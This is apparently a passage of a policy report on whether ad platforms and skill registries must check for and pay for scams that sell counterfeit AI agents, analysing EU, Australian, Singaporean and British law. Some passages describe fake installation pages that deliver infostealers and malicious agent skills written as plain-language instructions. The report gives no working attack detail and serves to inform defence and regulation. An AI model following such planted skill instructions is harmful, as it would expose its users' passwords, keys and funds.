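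Some people who dislike regulation accept that platforms should have a duty here. Parker (2026) writes in *Internet Scammers Need Oversight* that she generally resists government intervention but regards protection from crime as one of the government's proper jobs. Many scammers are abroad and out of reach, so the platform is one of the few parties a US court can hold to account. That is a reason to give platforms a duty, but not to make them liable for frauds they had no reasonable way to detect.

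## What does European Union law require of platforms?

European Union law requires Google to act on an ad for an AI agent once someone reports it, keep a public record of the ad, and assess and reduce the risk of illegal content on its search engine. It doesn't require Google to check in advance whether the buyer may use the agent's name. Only marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses must check identities beforehand, which leaves out most search ads and most free skills.

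Nearly all of these duties come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which gives some types of service more duties than others. Its broadest category is hosts, which store information for their users. Online platforms are hosts that also show the information to the public, and they have extra duties. Marketplaces where consumers make contracts with businesses have more. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. The European Commission supervises these services, which include Google Search and Bing.

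### When a platform becomes liable

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for what its users store, unless the host knows about illegal content and fails to remove it quickly. Illegal content means anything that breaks EU law or a member country's law, including consumer protection law, so an ad for a counterfeit agent qualifies. The Digital Services Act lists "paid referencing services", an EU term for search ads, as an example of hosting.

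A host can be criminally liable only if it actually knew of the illegal content, but it can be liable for damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a diligent business should have realised that the offers were illegal. Knowing in general that scammers buy ads is not enough.

Google probably knew nothing specific about the fake Claude Code ad before Dan Foley reported it, so anyone harmed earlier would have no claim. If Google had left the ad up after his report, it would have lost its protection from liability, whereas in the United States Section 230 would still have applied. Even without that protection, Google would be liable only if a national law held it responsible for the victim's loss. The Payment Services Regulation deals separately with what platforms owe to banks.

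The DSA requires hosts to act "expeditiously" but sets no deadline in hours. Taiwan allows 24 hours after an official notice, and the SCAM Act would allow up to 96 hours after a report.

Meta's threshold for banning advertisers could test the knowledge rule. If Meta's software rates an advertiser 90% likely to be a fraud, Meta charges it more and keeps running its ads. A victim could argue that Meta was aware of the fraud, and the higher price would be evidence that it took the rating seriously. Meta could reply that a rating of an advertiser isn't knowledge of any particular ad. How EU courts would decide is unclear.

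A host also loses protection if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. In *Google France* (2010), the Court of Justice held that charging for ads and setting the terms isn't enough, but that a role in writing the ad or choosing its keywords is relevant. The ruling long predates the AI tools that now write ad text. A European victim could make the argument that worked for a time in *Bouck*, but it would have the same weakness, because Google didn't write the malicious command on the landing page.

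Article 8 of the Digital Services Act forbids any general duty on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. A law requiring Google to check every ad's destination for every kind of fraud would probably conflict with it. A check limited to ads that offer a named AI agent is easier to defend, and Google can check an advertiser's identity without reading the ad at all. In *Russmedia* (2025), a case about a fake ad presenting a woman as a sex worker, the Court of Justice held that a classified-ads site must verify who is placing an ad that contains sensitive personal data before publishing it. Ads for fake agents rarely contain such data, so the ruling doesn't directly cover them.

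Under Article 7, hosts keep their protection when they voluntarily look for illegal content, which avoids the problem Prodigy faced in New York. But what a host finds this way can count as knowledge, and the host then has to act on it.

When David reported a fake Homebrew ad and a word-for-word copy appeared the next morning, his report gave Google knowledge only of the first ad. A court order could cover copies too, because the Court of Justice held in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019) that national courts may order a host to remove identical copies of an illegal post, and also versions so similar that the host needn't make a fresh judgment. An AI company could seek such an order against a fake installation page, but a scammer could probably rewrite the page before the court ruled.

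### Reports and appeals

Under Article 16, every host must let anyone report illegal content electronically. The host has to make it easy for people to explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, provide their name and email address, and state that they believe the report is accurate. The web address can be hard to give for a search ad, because the ad may not appear again when the same person repeats the search. The person reporting it may need to find the ad's entry in Google's public ad records.

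A report gives a host knowledge of illegal content if it would let a diligent host see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A report on a fake Claude Code page could easily meet this test by pointing to the genuine page and to a malware database that lists the address in the command. A report on Air AI probably couldn't, because Google would have needed to know what Air AI's customers had earned.

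The host must then decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner" and tell the reporter the result. If an online platform rejects the report, the reporter has at least six months to complain to the platform, and can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions aren't binding. This process does little against an ad that runs for a few hours.

The appeal rights are more useful to honest advertisers. A host that removes an ad or closes an account must give its reasons, and a platform can't decide appeals by software alone. Hosts don't have to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content", such as thousands of identical scam ads. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not let people challenge its moderation decisions effectively. The SCAM Act has no similar protections for a developer whose ads a platform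 blocks by mistake.

Article 23 requires a platform to suspend, after a warning, users who frequently provide obviously illegal content. The platform must consider the number of violations, their share of the user's total activity, how serious they are and, where possible, the user's intention. Meta's documents describe allowing some advertisers more than 500 strikes, which is hard to reconcile with this duty. The duty applies to the user and not just the account, so a platform should arguably keep out a suspended scammer who returns under another name, though it often can't recognize them without identity checks.

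### What the public can find out about an ad

Article 26 requires online platforms to show, for each ad, on whose behalf it runs, who paid for it if someone else did, and the main reasons why the viewer is seeing it. Under Article 39, very large services must also keep a public repository of ads. The repository must include each ad while it runs and for a year afterwards, and let people search by several criteria at once. For each ad, it must name the product or brand, the advertiser and the payer, and give the dates it ran and the number of people it reached.

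Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that their ad repositories are accurate and complete. KommAustria found that Meta doesn't verify the payer's name, so Meta may fall short of this. Google may also fall short, since it is hard to find scam ads in its repository by keyword. The Commission has enforced the repository rules at least once. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for defects in its ad repository and partly because the blue tick that X sold as a sign of verification misled people.

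Once a service removes an ad for breaking the law or its own rules, its ad repository must replace the ad's content and the names of the advertiser and payer with the grounds for removal. This protects a company whose account criminals hijacked, but it also hides the names a brand owner would need to trace a front company. Article 39 doesn't require the service to hide the ad's dates or the number of people it reached, so regulators can still total the exposure to removed ads.

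Article 40 also requires very large services to give the Commission the data it needs to monitor their compliance, and to give approved researchers access to data on serious risks. The Commission could therefore ask Google, under existing law, for the impressions and clicks of the 33 ad campaigns that Trend Micro counted.

### Trader traceability

The EU's strictest identity rule, Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, requires a marketplace to collect five kinds of information from a seller before the seller can offer or promote anything to consumers in the EU.

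| What the seller provides | Do buyers see it? | How the marketplace could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, phone number and email address | Yes | Trade register or EU database of VAT numbers |
| Copy of an identity document, or an electronic ID | No | The document itself |
| Payment account details | No | Certified account statement |
| Trade register and registration number, if any | Yes | The register |
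| A promise to offer only lawful products and services | Yes | Little to check in advance |

The marketplace must make "best efforts" to assess whether this information is reliable and complete, using free official databases or documents from the seller. The European Parliament and Council explain that this doesn't require excessive or costly online research or disproportionate in-person checks. A marketplace that has made best efforts doesn't guarantee the information, and the seller is responsible for its accuracy. If the marketplace has reason to think a detail is wrong, it must ask for a correction and suspend sales to EU consumers until the seller provides one.

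A front company such as CoinSun or a thief using a hijacked seller account would probably pass these checks, for the same reasons that they pass advertiser verification. Article 30 doesn't require platforms to check whether a seller may use a brand's name, and a criminal can falsely promise to obey the law.

The rule is more useful after a fraud, because a victim or the police can get a legal order for the seller's details. But the marketplace must delete those details six months after its contract with the seller ends. A person whose stolen passwords are used in a theft a year later may find the record gone.

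Marketplaces must also make reasonable efforts to run random checks of official databases for products that authorities have identified as illegal. This duty doesn't cover ThreatFox, the malware database that contained the fake Claude Code address, because ThreatFox isn't official. An EU agency could bring counterfeit agents under the duty by publishing its own machine-readable list of them.

Under Article 32, a marketplace that learns it carried an illegal product must tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months that it was illegal, who sold it and how to seek redress. If the marketplace lacks some buyers' contact details, it must publish this information. This resembles the duty to warn that American courts have been reluctant to impose on platforms. A prompt warning could help buyers of a fake agent more than a refund would.

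### Why most ads and free skills fall outside

The trader traceability rules apply only to platforms that let consumers "conclude distance contracts with traders", meaning that a person can buy from a business there without meeting it. Google Search doesn't usually allow this, because someone who clicks an ad goes to another website and makes any contract with the seller there.

Article 30 does cover ads inside a marketplace, because it applies to sellers who promote products as well as those who list them. Read literally, it might cover every business that advertises on a platform where some businesses also sell, such as Facebook. Meta could answer that the DSA applies its rules service by service, so Facebook's shopping features don't bring the rest of its ads under Article 30. Meta seems to have the better argument, but the wording leaves room for a challenge.

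Small firms are exempt from the marketplace rules and from most of the rules for online platforms. Under the EU's general definition, a small firm has fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. The exemption lasts for 12 months after a firm outgrows the limits, and it doesn't apply to very large services.

The DSA would treat two typical frauds as follows.

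| Duty | Fake Claude Code ad on Google Search | Free malicious skill on ClawHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove after learning of it, or risk liability (Article 6) | Yes | Yes |
| Accept and decide on reports (Article 16) | Yes | Yes |
| Show who is behind an ad (Article 26) | Disputed | No, it isn't an ad |
| Verify the seller's identity (Article 30) | No | Probably not |
| Assess and reduce risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Yes | No, unless it reaches 45 million users |
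| Keep a public ad repository (Article 39) | Yes | No |

Whether Article 26 applies to Google is disputed because the article binds "online platforms", and the DSA defines search engines separately. Google's ad service fits the definition of a platform, since it stores ads and shows them to the public at the advertiser's request. The dispute has little practical effect here because Google already displays the advertiser's name.

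The website that hosts the fake installation page must also accept reports. For the ads that led to shared conversations on claude.ai, the host was Anthropic. Reporting the page as well as the ad is worthwhile because removing the page disables every ad that leads to it, including any on other search engines.

Article 30 may not apply to free skills. The publisher must be a "trader", someone acting for business purposes, and many skill authors are hobbyists. There must also be a contract, and it is doubtful whether downloading a free text file creates one. Even if both conditions were met, the registry might be small enough to be exempt. Article 30 would apply much more clearly to a registry that sold paid skills, which would have to identify its business sellers if it were large enough. Criminals would then have a reason to pose as hobbyists. Requiring every publisher of skills that run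 commands to prove their identity would remove that incentive, but it would also burden real hobbyists.

ClawHub's published rules let signed-in users report a skill, but Article 16 of the DSA gives that right to "any individual or entity". If ClawHub has enough European users for the DSA to apply, it may be in breach unless it also accepts reports from people without an account, such as security researchers who find malware there.

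ClawHub blocks the skills it judges malicious, as Article 6 requires, but leaves those it labels suspicious available with a warning. Many of those skills are harmless, so the label alone is weak evidence that ClawHub knew a particular one was illegal. The label would be stronger evidence alongside other facts, such as a security company's published report about the same skill.

### Risk duties and the first fines

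Articles 34 and 35 are the part of the DSA most likely to make platforms run checks before publication. At least once a year, very large services must assess the serious risks that their design and use create, including the spread of illegal content, taking their advertising systems into account. They must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. They must also pay for an independent audit every year.

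The services choose the measures, so Google can decide that a brand authorisation check is unnecessary. This flexibility also lets the Commission object that Google's measures aren't working, without needing a law that names each fraud. It is unsettled how much the Commission can demand this way before it imposes the general monitoring obligation that Article 8 forbids.

The Commission has now fined two marketplaces for failing in these duties. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the shopping site Temu based its risk assessment on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated how often its customers encountered illegal goods. The Commission relied partly on an independent testing company, which bought products from the site and found that a very high percentage of the selected chargers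 failed basic safety tests.

The Commission could have similar tests run on the ads that appear in searches for popular agents, and compare the results with Google's and Microsoft's risk assessments. If either company's assessment discussed fraud only in general terms, the Temu decision would be a useful precedent against that company.

AliExpress, a Chinese marketplace, had already promised to strengthen its verification of sellers "through relevant technological means" and to let buyers reach seller details directly from each product page, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025). The commitments run for five years, an independent trustee reports on them, and any breach counts as a breach of the DSA. Because AliExpress settled the traceability issue this way, the Commission did not rule on how thorough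 "best efforts" must be.

Another commitment concerns "hidden links", in which a seller uses a fake listing to sell something illegal, usually a counterfeit. This resembles cloaking, since the listing that reviewers see isn't the real offer. AliExpress agreed to add checks by an outside specialist and to punish sellers and promoters who take part.

A year later, on 20 July, the European Commission announced a €550 million fine against AliExpress for failing to assess and limit the sale of illegal products (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is the largest DSA fine so far, according to Corder (2026) in *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*. AliExpress said the fine was disproportionate and didn't reflect the company's improvements.

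AliExpress's failings are familiar from fraudulent advertising. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that AliExpress overestimated how well its detection worked and underestimated its moderators' workload. It often recommended or advertised illegal products before removing them, and didn't properly measure whether they came back in similar forms. Stores that sold illegal goods stayed open. Sellers also avoided checks by listing products under the wrong category, much as scammers can avoid Google's check on financial ads by offering a free book. Scammers could evade a strict check on ads for AI agents in the same way unless the platform itself decided which ads the check covered.

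AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan to fix these problems. The Commission's final decision on the plan isn't due until about 20 December, so it is too early to know whether the fine has reduced illegal sales.

### The case against Meta

The European Commission first applied the risk duties to scam ads in its preliminary findings of 3 December 2026. It says that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram have produced billions of impressions in the EU. It preliminarily found that Meta hadn't properly assessed the likelihood or severity of the risk. Nor had Meta studied particular tactics, such as AI-generated endorsements in which public figures seem to have grown rich from an investment. Meta had identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but the risk stayed largely the same.

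The Commission favours verifying advertisers as a way of knowing "who is behind advertisements". It found that Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. An identity check would make such accounts harder to create. The Commission gives verification as one example of what Meta could do, along with training reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks early. It hasn't said that the DSA requires every platform to verify every advertiser.

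Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to its removal of 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams, the Associated Press reports. Its spokesman Andy Stone argued that the Commission had overlooked work that users don't see (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*). The removals don't answer the Commission's main complaint, since a company can remove millions of ads and still misjudge how many it misses.

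Meta can now examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue. A fine the size of AliExpress's, about $629 million, would equal roughly one month of Meta's worldwide revenue from high-risk scam ads, which the company estimated at $7 billion a year. The fine wouldn't go to victims, but Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the DSA. Each victim would have to show that Meta's breach, and not just the scammer, caused the loss.

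Enforcement is slow. The Commission took almost 19 months from opening its Temu case to the fine, and 28 months for AliExpress. It opened the Meta case in April 2024 and took more than 31 months to reach preliminary findings. Fines can change how a platform works for years afterwards, but they come too late to stop a particular fake agent campaign, which may last only weeks.

The findings also don't cover Google, which sold most of the known ads for fake agents. In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, BEUC asks the Commission to investigate Google and TikTok as well. In September 2025 the Commission formally asked Google, Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com how they manage the risk of financial scams, without accusing them of wrongdoing.

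### When software counts as a product

Two newer EU laws treat software as a product, which could make a company responsible for distributing it even when the DSA wouldn't. Neither law is likely to help many victims of fake agents.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof of fault. An agent that steals its user's passwords is surely defective, because it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. But the directive covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim didn't use for work, not purely financial loss. An infostealer copies data and leaves the original intact, so a person whose savings vanish would probably have no claim under the directive, though someone whose family photos the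 malware deleted might.

Victims can rarely find the criminal who made a counterfeit agent. If no responsible company in the EU can be identified, a victim can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to a marketplace that only connects buyers and sellers if its presentation of the product would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, is the supplier. Clearly labelling the seller would usually prevent that impression. Google doesn't supply the software that its advertisers offer, so running an ad shouldn't by itself make Google a distributor.

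The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Most of it will apply from 11 December 2027. Distributors will then have to check that a product carries the CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules, and that the manufacturer has supplied the required documents and contact details. They must not supply a product if they have reason to believe it breaks the requirements, and they must warn the authorities if it poses a significant security risk.

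These duties would suit a shop that sells software, but they may not apply to public registries. According to the act's explanatory text, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market. ClawHub could become a distributor if it supplied skills as part of a business. Some harmful skills may not count as software either, because the act defines software as computer code and these skills consist only of plain-language instructions to an agent.

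Even where the act applies, the CE mark offers weak protection against counterfeits. Manufacturers of most software assess their own products and add the mark themselves, and a criminal who copies Anthropic's installation page can copy the mark too. To detect the fake, a distributor would have to ask Anthropic whether the product was genuine.

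## Should platforms pay for the losses of people who are defrauded?

A platform that learns of a fraud and leaves it online should bear the losses that follow. The EU is close to adopting a similar rule, but it would compensate banks rather than victims, and it would fail to cover much of what a fake AI agent steals.

### A duty to check and a duty to pay

A duty to check requires a platform to take a particular step, such as verifying advertisers, and a platform that does so owes nothing more even if a scam gets through. A duty to pay, a form of loss-shifting, lets the platform choose its own steps but makes it pay when a scam succeeds.

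The economic argument for a duty to pay is that whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply should bear it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose a check on ads for AI agents would cost Google $1 million a year and prevent $5 million in thefts. Google saves $1 million by not checking if victims bear the losses, but saves $4 million by checking if it has to bear them itself. It would then have a reason to run the check even if no regulator knew the check existed.

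A platform that pays for each theft has a reason to respond within days when criminals change their methods, which they do faster than governments write rules. In January 2026, a regulator might sensibly have told platforms to refuse software ads that led to unfamiliar domains, but by February attackers were advertising pages on claude.ai, a familiar domain.

For counterfeit agents, the ad platform can usually prevent the loss most easily. To detect the fraud, the victim would have to decode the address in a command. The victim's bank might see an odd payment weeks later, with nothing to connect it to an ad. Google could see that a nutrition company had started advertising a coding tool. The argument is weaker for a seller like Air AI, which made some of its promises by telephone.

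### What the EU has agreed

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it isn't law yet. According to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026), the Council adopted it on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. If the EU publishes it in January 2027, those rules will start in October or November 2028.

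The final text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) separates two kinds of fraudulent payment. If a criminal makes a payment without the customer's consent, for example with a stolen login, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. If a criminal persuades a consumer to make the payment, the consumer has a right to a refund only if the criminal posed as the consumer's own bank, for instance through a copy of its website, and the consumer reports the fraud to the bank and the police. Someone who pays a fake investment adviser or a dishonest seller of AI agents gets no refund under this rule.

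A bank that has refunded a customer can recover the money from an ad platform or other host if illegal content on the host's service led to the payment and the host has lost its liability protection under the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* describes this as liability for platforms that fail to remove fraudulent content after being told about it. The final text is a little broader, because a host can become aware of illegal content without a report.

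Suppose an ad for a copy of a bank's website starts running on Monday. Customers lose €30,000 by Wednesday morning, when a bank reports the ad, and another €20,000 before Google removes it on Friday. The customers' banks refund all €50,000. If a court decides that Google should have removed the ad as soon as it received the report, the banks can recover €20,000 from Google but not the other €30,000. This rule gives Google a strong reason to remove reported ads quickly but hardly any reason to check ads before they run.

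Banks must also report fraudulent content to the host without undue delay when it leads to payment fraud. They hear from victims early and will have money at stake, so their reports may be better than those of ordinary users. Banks can also afford to test in court whether Meta's own fraud ratings of advertisers count as knowledge. A bank would still have to trace each payment to a particular ad, and the preamble leaves banks' claims against other companies to national law.

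Very large platforms and search engines must also ask anyone who advertises a regulated financial service for proof of authorisation, and refuse the ad without it. They must make "best efforts" to check the proof, for example against public registers, if software can do this proportionately. Google already runs a similar licence check, and a scammer could avoid either check by advertising a free book. The EU duty might cover an agent that trades shares for its user, but not a coding agent. According to a covering note from the Council of the European Union (2026), the European Commission will enforce the rules for these very large services.

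The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that the regulation's duty to cooperate against fraud is too weak for companies outside the payments industry. But the regulation requires the largest platforms and search engines to alert users to new kinds of online scam. Google could comply cheaply by showing a warning beside results for "install Claude Code".

### How Australia, Singapore and Britain divide the cost

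Australia comes closest to letting victims claim from platforms directly. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires companies in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. If a company fails, a victim can complain to it, then to an outside dispute body, and can sue for damages. If a bank, a phone company and a platform all failed, each could have to pay a share.

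The Australian definition of a scam includes deception to obtain personal information, so a fake installer that steals passwords should qualify. The government also planned to cover paid search ads. However, the framework binds a sector only after a minister designates it. In late 2025, the Treasury planned the first designations for mid-2026 and the detailed codes for later, so any duties on platforms are at most a few months old.

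Under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, banks and phone companies must cover losses from phishing that tricks people into entering their bank details on fake sites, if the companies missed required checks. A bank that missed one of its listed checks pays the whole loss. If only the phone company missed a check, it pays. If neither did, the victim bears the loss. Each company therefore knows in advance which checks it must make to avoid paying. The framework does not cover platforms or losses from malware, so it would not help most victims of a counterfeit agent.

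Platforms in Singapore come under the Online Criminal Harms Act instead. Its codes require designated services to verify risky sellers and advertisers, and the police can order a platform to act. They gave Meta such an order in September 2025 over Facebook ads and profiles that impersonated government officials. Reuters reports that in February 2024 the police traced more than 90% of social media fraud victims to Facebook or Instagram. Meta may be fined in Singapore, but neither scheme requires it to compensate those victims.

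Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The scheme covers only payment firms, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Combatting payment account fraud* notes, though platforms must carry out checks. The Payments Association (2026), a trade body for payment firms, puts British losses to this type of fraud at £450.7 million in 2024 and adds that the scams often begin on social media, messaging services or online marketplaces.

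The Online Safety Act 2023 requires Britain's largest social networks and search engines to use proportionate systems to keep fraudulent ads from users, and to quickly remove any they learn about. These duties can't take full effect until Ofcom, the regulator, has listed the services they cover and issued a code. In late 2025, Ofcom planned to publish the list in July 2026, so the duties are unlikely to apply before 2027.

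| Law | What platforms owe | Who can enforce it | Maximum cost to a platform | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | Compensation for refunds after leaving up illegal content they knew about | Banks | The amount refunded | Final vote due 14 December; would apply from late 2028 |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Reasonable steps against scams | Regulators and victims | The greatest of about A$50 million, three times the gain or 30% of turnover, plus damages | In force, but binds only designated sectors |
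| Singapore, Online Criminal Harms Act | Verification of risky advertisers; obedience to police orders | The state | S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day, for ignoring an order | In force |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Systems to prevent and remove fraudulent ads | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | Advertising duties probably not before 2027 |

Hong Kong chose a voluntary scheme. Reuters reported that in July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that Hong Kong had relaxed rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta staff had helped the regulators draft an "anti-scam charter", and the lobbyist wrote that its final wording "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that those involved had no power to impose verification themselves.

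### How liability changes the decision to ban

Meta's 95% threshold for bans implies, by the formula C / (C + D), that wrongly banning an honest advertiser (C) costs Meta 19 times as much as missing a scammer (D). Liability raises D and leaves C alone. If D becomes five times as large, the threshold falls to:

19 / (19 + 5) = 0.79

Meta would then ban advertisers with scores between 79% and 95%, whom it now charges more but allows to keep advertising. If there were 1,000 of them, spread evenly across that range, and the scores were accurate, about 870 would be scammers and 130 would be honest. The change would do more good than harm if letting about seven scammers stay is worse than wrongly banning one honest business. The case for a ban is weaker near 79%, where about one in five of the banned advertisers would be honest.

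Instead of banning all 1,000 accounts, the platform could avoid liability by pausing them and asking for proof of identity and of permission to use the brand. Most of the 130 honest advertisers could return within days, while the scammers would have to forge documents or give up. Advertisers with neither the documents nor the time would still be unable to advertise, and this would affect small businesses most.

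Whether D rises fivefold depends on how much of the victims' loss the platform has to cover. Suppose victims lose $3 for every $1 of advertising. A platform that had to cover the whole loss would lose $2 on each $1 of scam ads it sold. If it had to cover only one-twentieth, it would pay 15 cents and keep 85. One-twentieth is realistic for a law that relies on complaints, since only 4.8% of the fraud victims in the study that the FTC cites had complained. Even triple damages, which the SCAM Act would allow in some victims' suits, would raise the platform's payment to only 45 cents.

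Bank refunds should lead to more claims against platforms, because customers who can get their money back have a reason to report the theft, and banks that refund them have a reason to recover the money from the platform.

### Meta's $9.3 billion estimate

Meta calculated in an internal analysis that it could cost the company up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses, according to Reuters. In a 2025 ranking of its regulatory, legal, reputational and financial risks, Meta gave its handling of scams the highest possible risk score.

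The figure is an upper limit for a much broader rule than the one the EU has agreed. The EU rule covers only losses that banks refund, and only when the platform knew about the content. Reuters does not say what period the figure covers. Britain's losses in 2024 were £450.7 million (about $600 million), or 6% of the estimate, and not all of them began on Meta's services. The estimate must therefore be based on much larger losses elsewhere, several years of payments, or penalties on top of compensation.

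Even so, the $9.3 billion estimate suggests how liability could change Meta's choices. Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion. If the $9.3 billion is a yearly figure, and payouts fell by 29%, as scam ads did in Meta's tests, verification would save about $2.7 billion a year. That would cover the checks, but not all of the 4.8% of revenue that Meta feared losing.

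### Over-removal, small hosts and careless users

If platforms become liable once an ad is reported, they could end up removing almost every reported ad. Suppose an ad would earn a platform €50, and leaving it up would cost €20,000 if the report were true. By the same threshold formula, the platform should remove the ad if the report has even a 0.25% chance of being right. A competitor could exploit this by filing false reports.

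The Digital Services Act offers some protection against over-removal. It lets advertisers appeal and makes platforms suspend people who frequently file clearly baseless reports. A vague report also doesn't count as giving the platform knowledge of a fraud. A report about a counterfeit agent is often quick to settle, because Anthropic can confirm whether it authorised an installation page. A complaint that an honest but mediocre agent doesn't work as advertised is much harder to judge, so there is a real risk that a platform will remove it wrongly.

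The EU's check on financial ads applies only to very large services, but banks can seek compensation from hosts of any size. A small registry that overlooked a report over a weekend might owe more than it earns in a year. It can avoid this by acting on reports, which takes little work when there are few. Exempting small hosts would encourage criminals to move to them, as attackers moved their fake Claude pages from GitLab to claude.ai. Lawmakers could instead cap what a small host owes, but keep the cap high enough that the host still has reason to read reports.

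The preamble to the EU regulation warns that refunding every fraud might cause "moral hazard", meaning that people take less care when someone else pays. This objection applies to refunding customers but not to letting banks recover the money from platforms, because a customer who has already been refunded has no reason to care whether the bank or Google ends up paying.

The EU also limits refunds for careless customers. In October 2026 the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a Polish woman who had entered her login on a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. The court held that the bank had to refund her at once, even if it thought her grossly negligent, and could try to recover the money from her afterwards. The new regulation will weaken this protection by giving banks 15 business days to investigate before they pay or refuse, if they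 have objective reasons to suspect gross negligence.

Gross negligence means a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a card's security details in plain view beside the card. Someone who pasted a command from a fake Claude Code page should rarely count as grossly negligent, since the genuine product is also installed by pasting a command. The regulation also lists the fraud's novelty and complexity as factors to consider.

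Some critics argue that platforms are the wrong companies to charge. ECIPE's *Shared Liability*, a think-tank paper about an earlier draft that spread liability to platforms and telecoms companies, points out that payment firms oversee and control the transactions. That is a good reason for banks to pay first. But banks don't see the ads, and if they bear the whole loss, platforms have less reason to act.

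EuroISPA (2024), which represents internet providers, wanted to drop the refund rule and teach people digital skills instead. It argued that communications companies can't be held responsible for what criminals do through their services. That argument is persuasive for a company that only carries calls or email, but an ad platform reviews each ad and takes money for showing it. The final EU text also holds the platform responsible only for its own failure to act once it knows about the fraud.

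### Losses that no bank refunds

Banks can recover from platforms only what they have refunded, and fake agents often steal things that banks don't refund.

| What the victim loses | Must a bank refund it under the EU text? | Could the platform have to pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money sent with a stolen bank login | Usually | Yes, if it knew about the ad and left it up |
| Cryptocurrency from the victim's own wallet | No | No |
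| Work passwords, company code or cloud keys | No | No |
| Money paid to a seller like Air AI | Not under these rules | No |

The regulation could still help some victims of infostealers, because a payment made with a stolen bank login is unauthorised. The payment is harder to trace to an ad if the thief waits weeks before using the login. Banks could ask customers who report unauthorised payments whether they recently installed software from an ad, and compare the answers with security companies' lists of malicious pages.

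Crypto-wallet files were among the main targets of MacSync, the infostealer in the campaign that Trend Micro tracked. A thief can empty a wallet that the victim holds personally without going through a bank, so no bank can refund the victim or recover the money. A stolen cloud key can cost an employer far more than the balance of one employee's account, and that loss doesn't involve a bank payment either.

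Letting victims claim directly from platforms would cover more of these losses, and Australia's framework and Taiwan's shared liability both go some way toward this. Victims would still have to show that the ad led to the theft. A law could remove that requirement by charging the platform a fixed sum for every click it sells on a fraudulent ad after receiving a valid report about it. Google already records the clicks. The fake Claude Desktop page on Bing compromised roughly one organisation for every 245 views. If each compromise cost $10,000 on average, a charge of about $40 a click would match the expected loss. The money could go into a fund for people who can show that the malware was on their computer.

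A platform that removed ads promptly would pay almost nothing under such a charge. The charge also would not apply to clicks made before the report, which may be all the clicks on an ad that runs for only a few hours.

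## Which duties would keep out the most fake agents, and at what cost?

Checking whether an advertiser is authorized to offer the product it names would probably keep out more counterfeit agents than any other single duty, and would cost far less than verifying every advertiser. The check works only if the ad platform decides for itself which ads need it, because criminals will describe their ads as something else. Harmful add-ons need different measures because their publishers usually don't buy ads. None of the duties compared here would have stopped Air AI before its first sale.

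### Identity checks and spending limits

Identity verification keeps out criminals who open new accounts under false names. It misses front companies, hijacked accounts and sellers like Air AI that use their own names. The best evidence that verification works is the fall of up to 29% in Meta's tests, which covered scam ads in general rather than ads for software.

The platform pays for the checks. Meta's managers also feared that verifying everyone would reduce sales of a business badge that includes an identity check and sells for up to $349.99 a month, according to the Reuters report that Carrier Management (2025) republished. Lawmakers needn't count those lost sales as a cost of the duty, because Meta's customers would save what Meta lost.

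A platform can also verify only one kind of advertiser. In 2018, after Russian advertisers had posed as American activists, Facebook began asking buyers of political ads for an identity document and a confirmed US address. A similar rule for software ads would exempt businesses that don't advertise software, such as a local ice cream shop.

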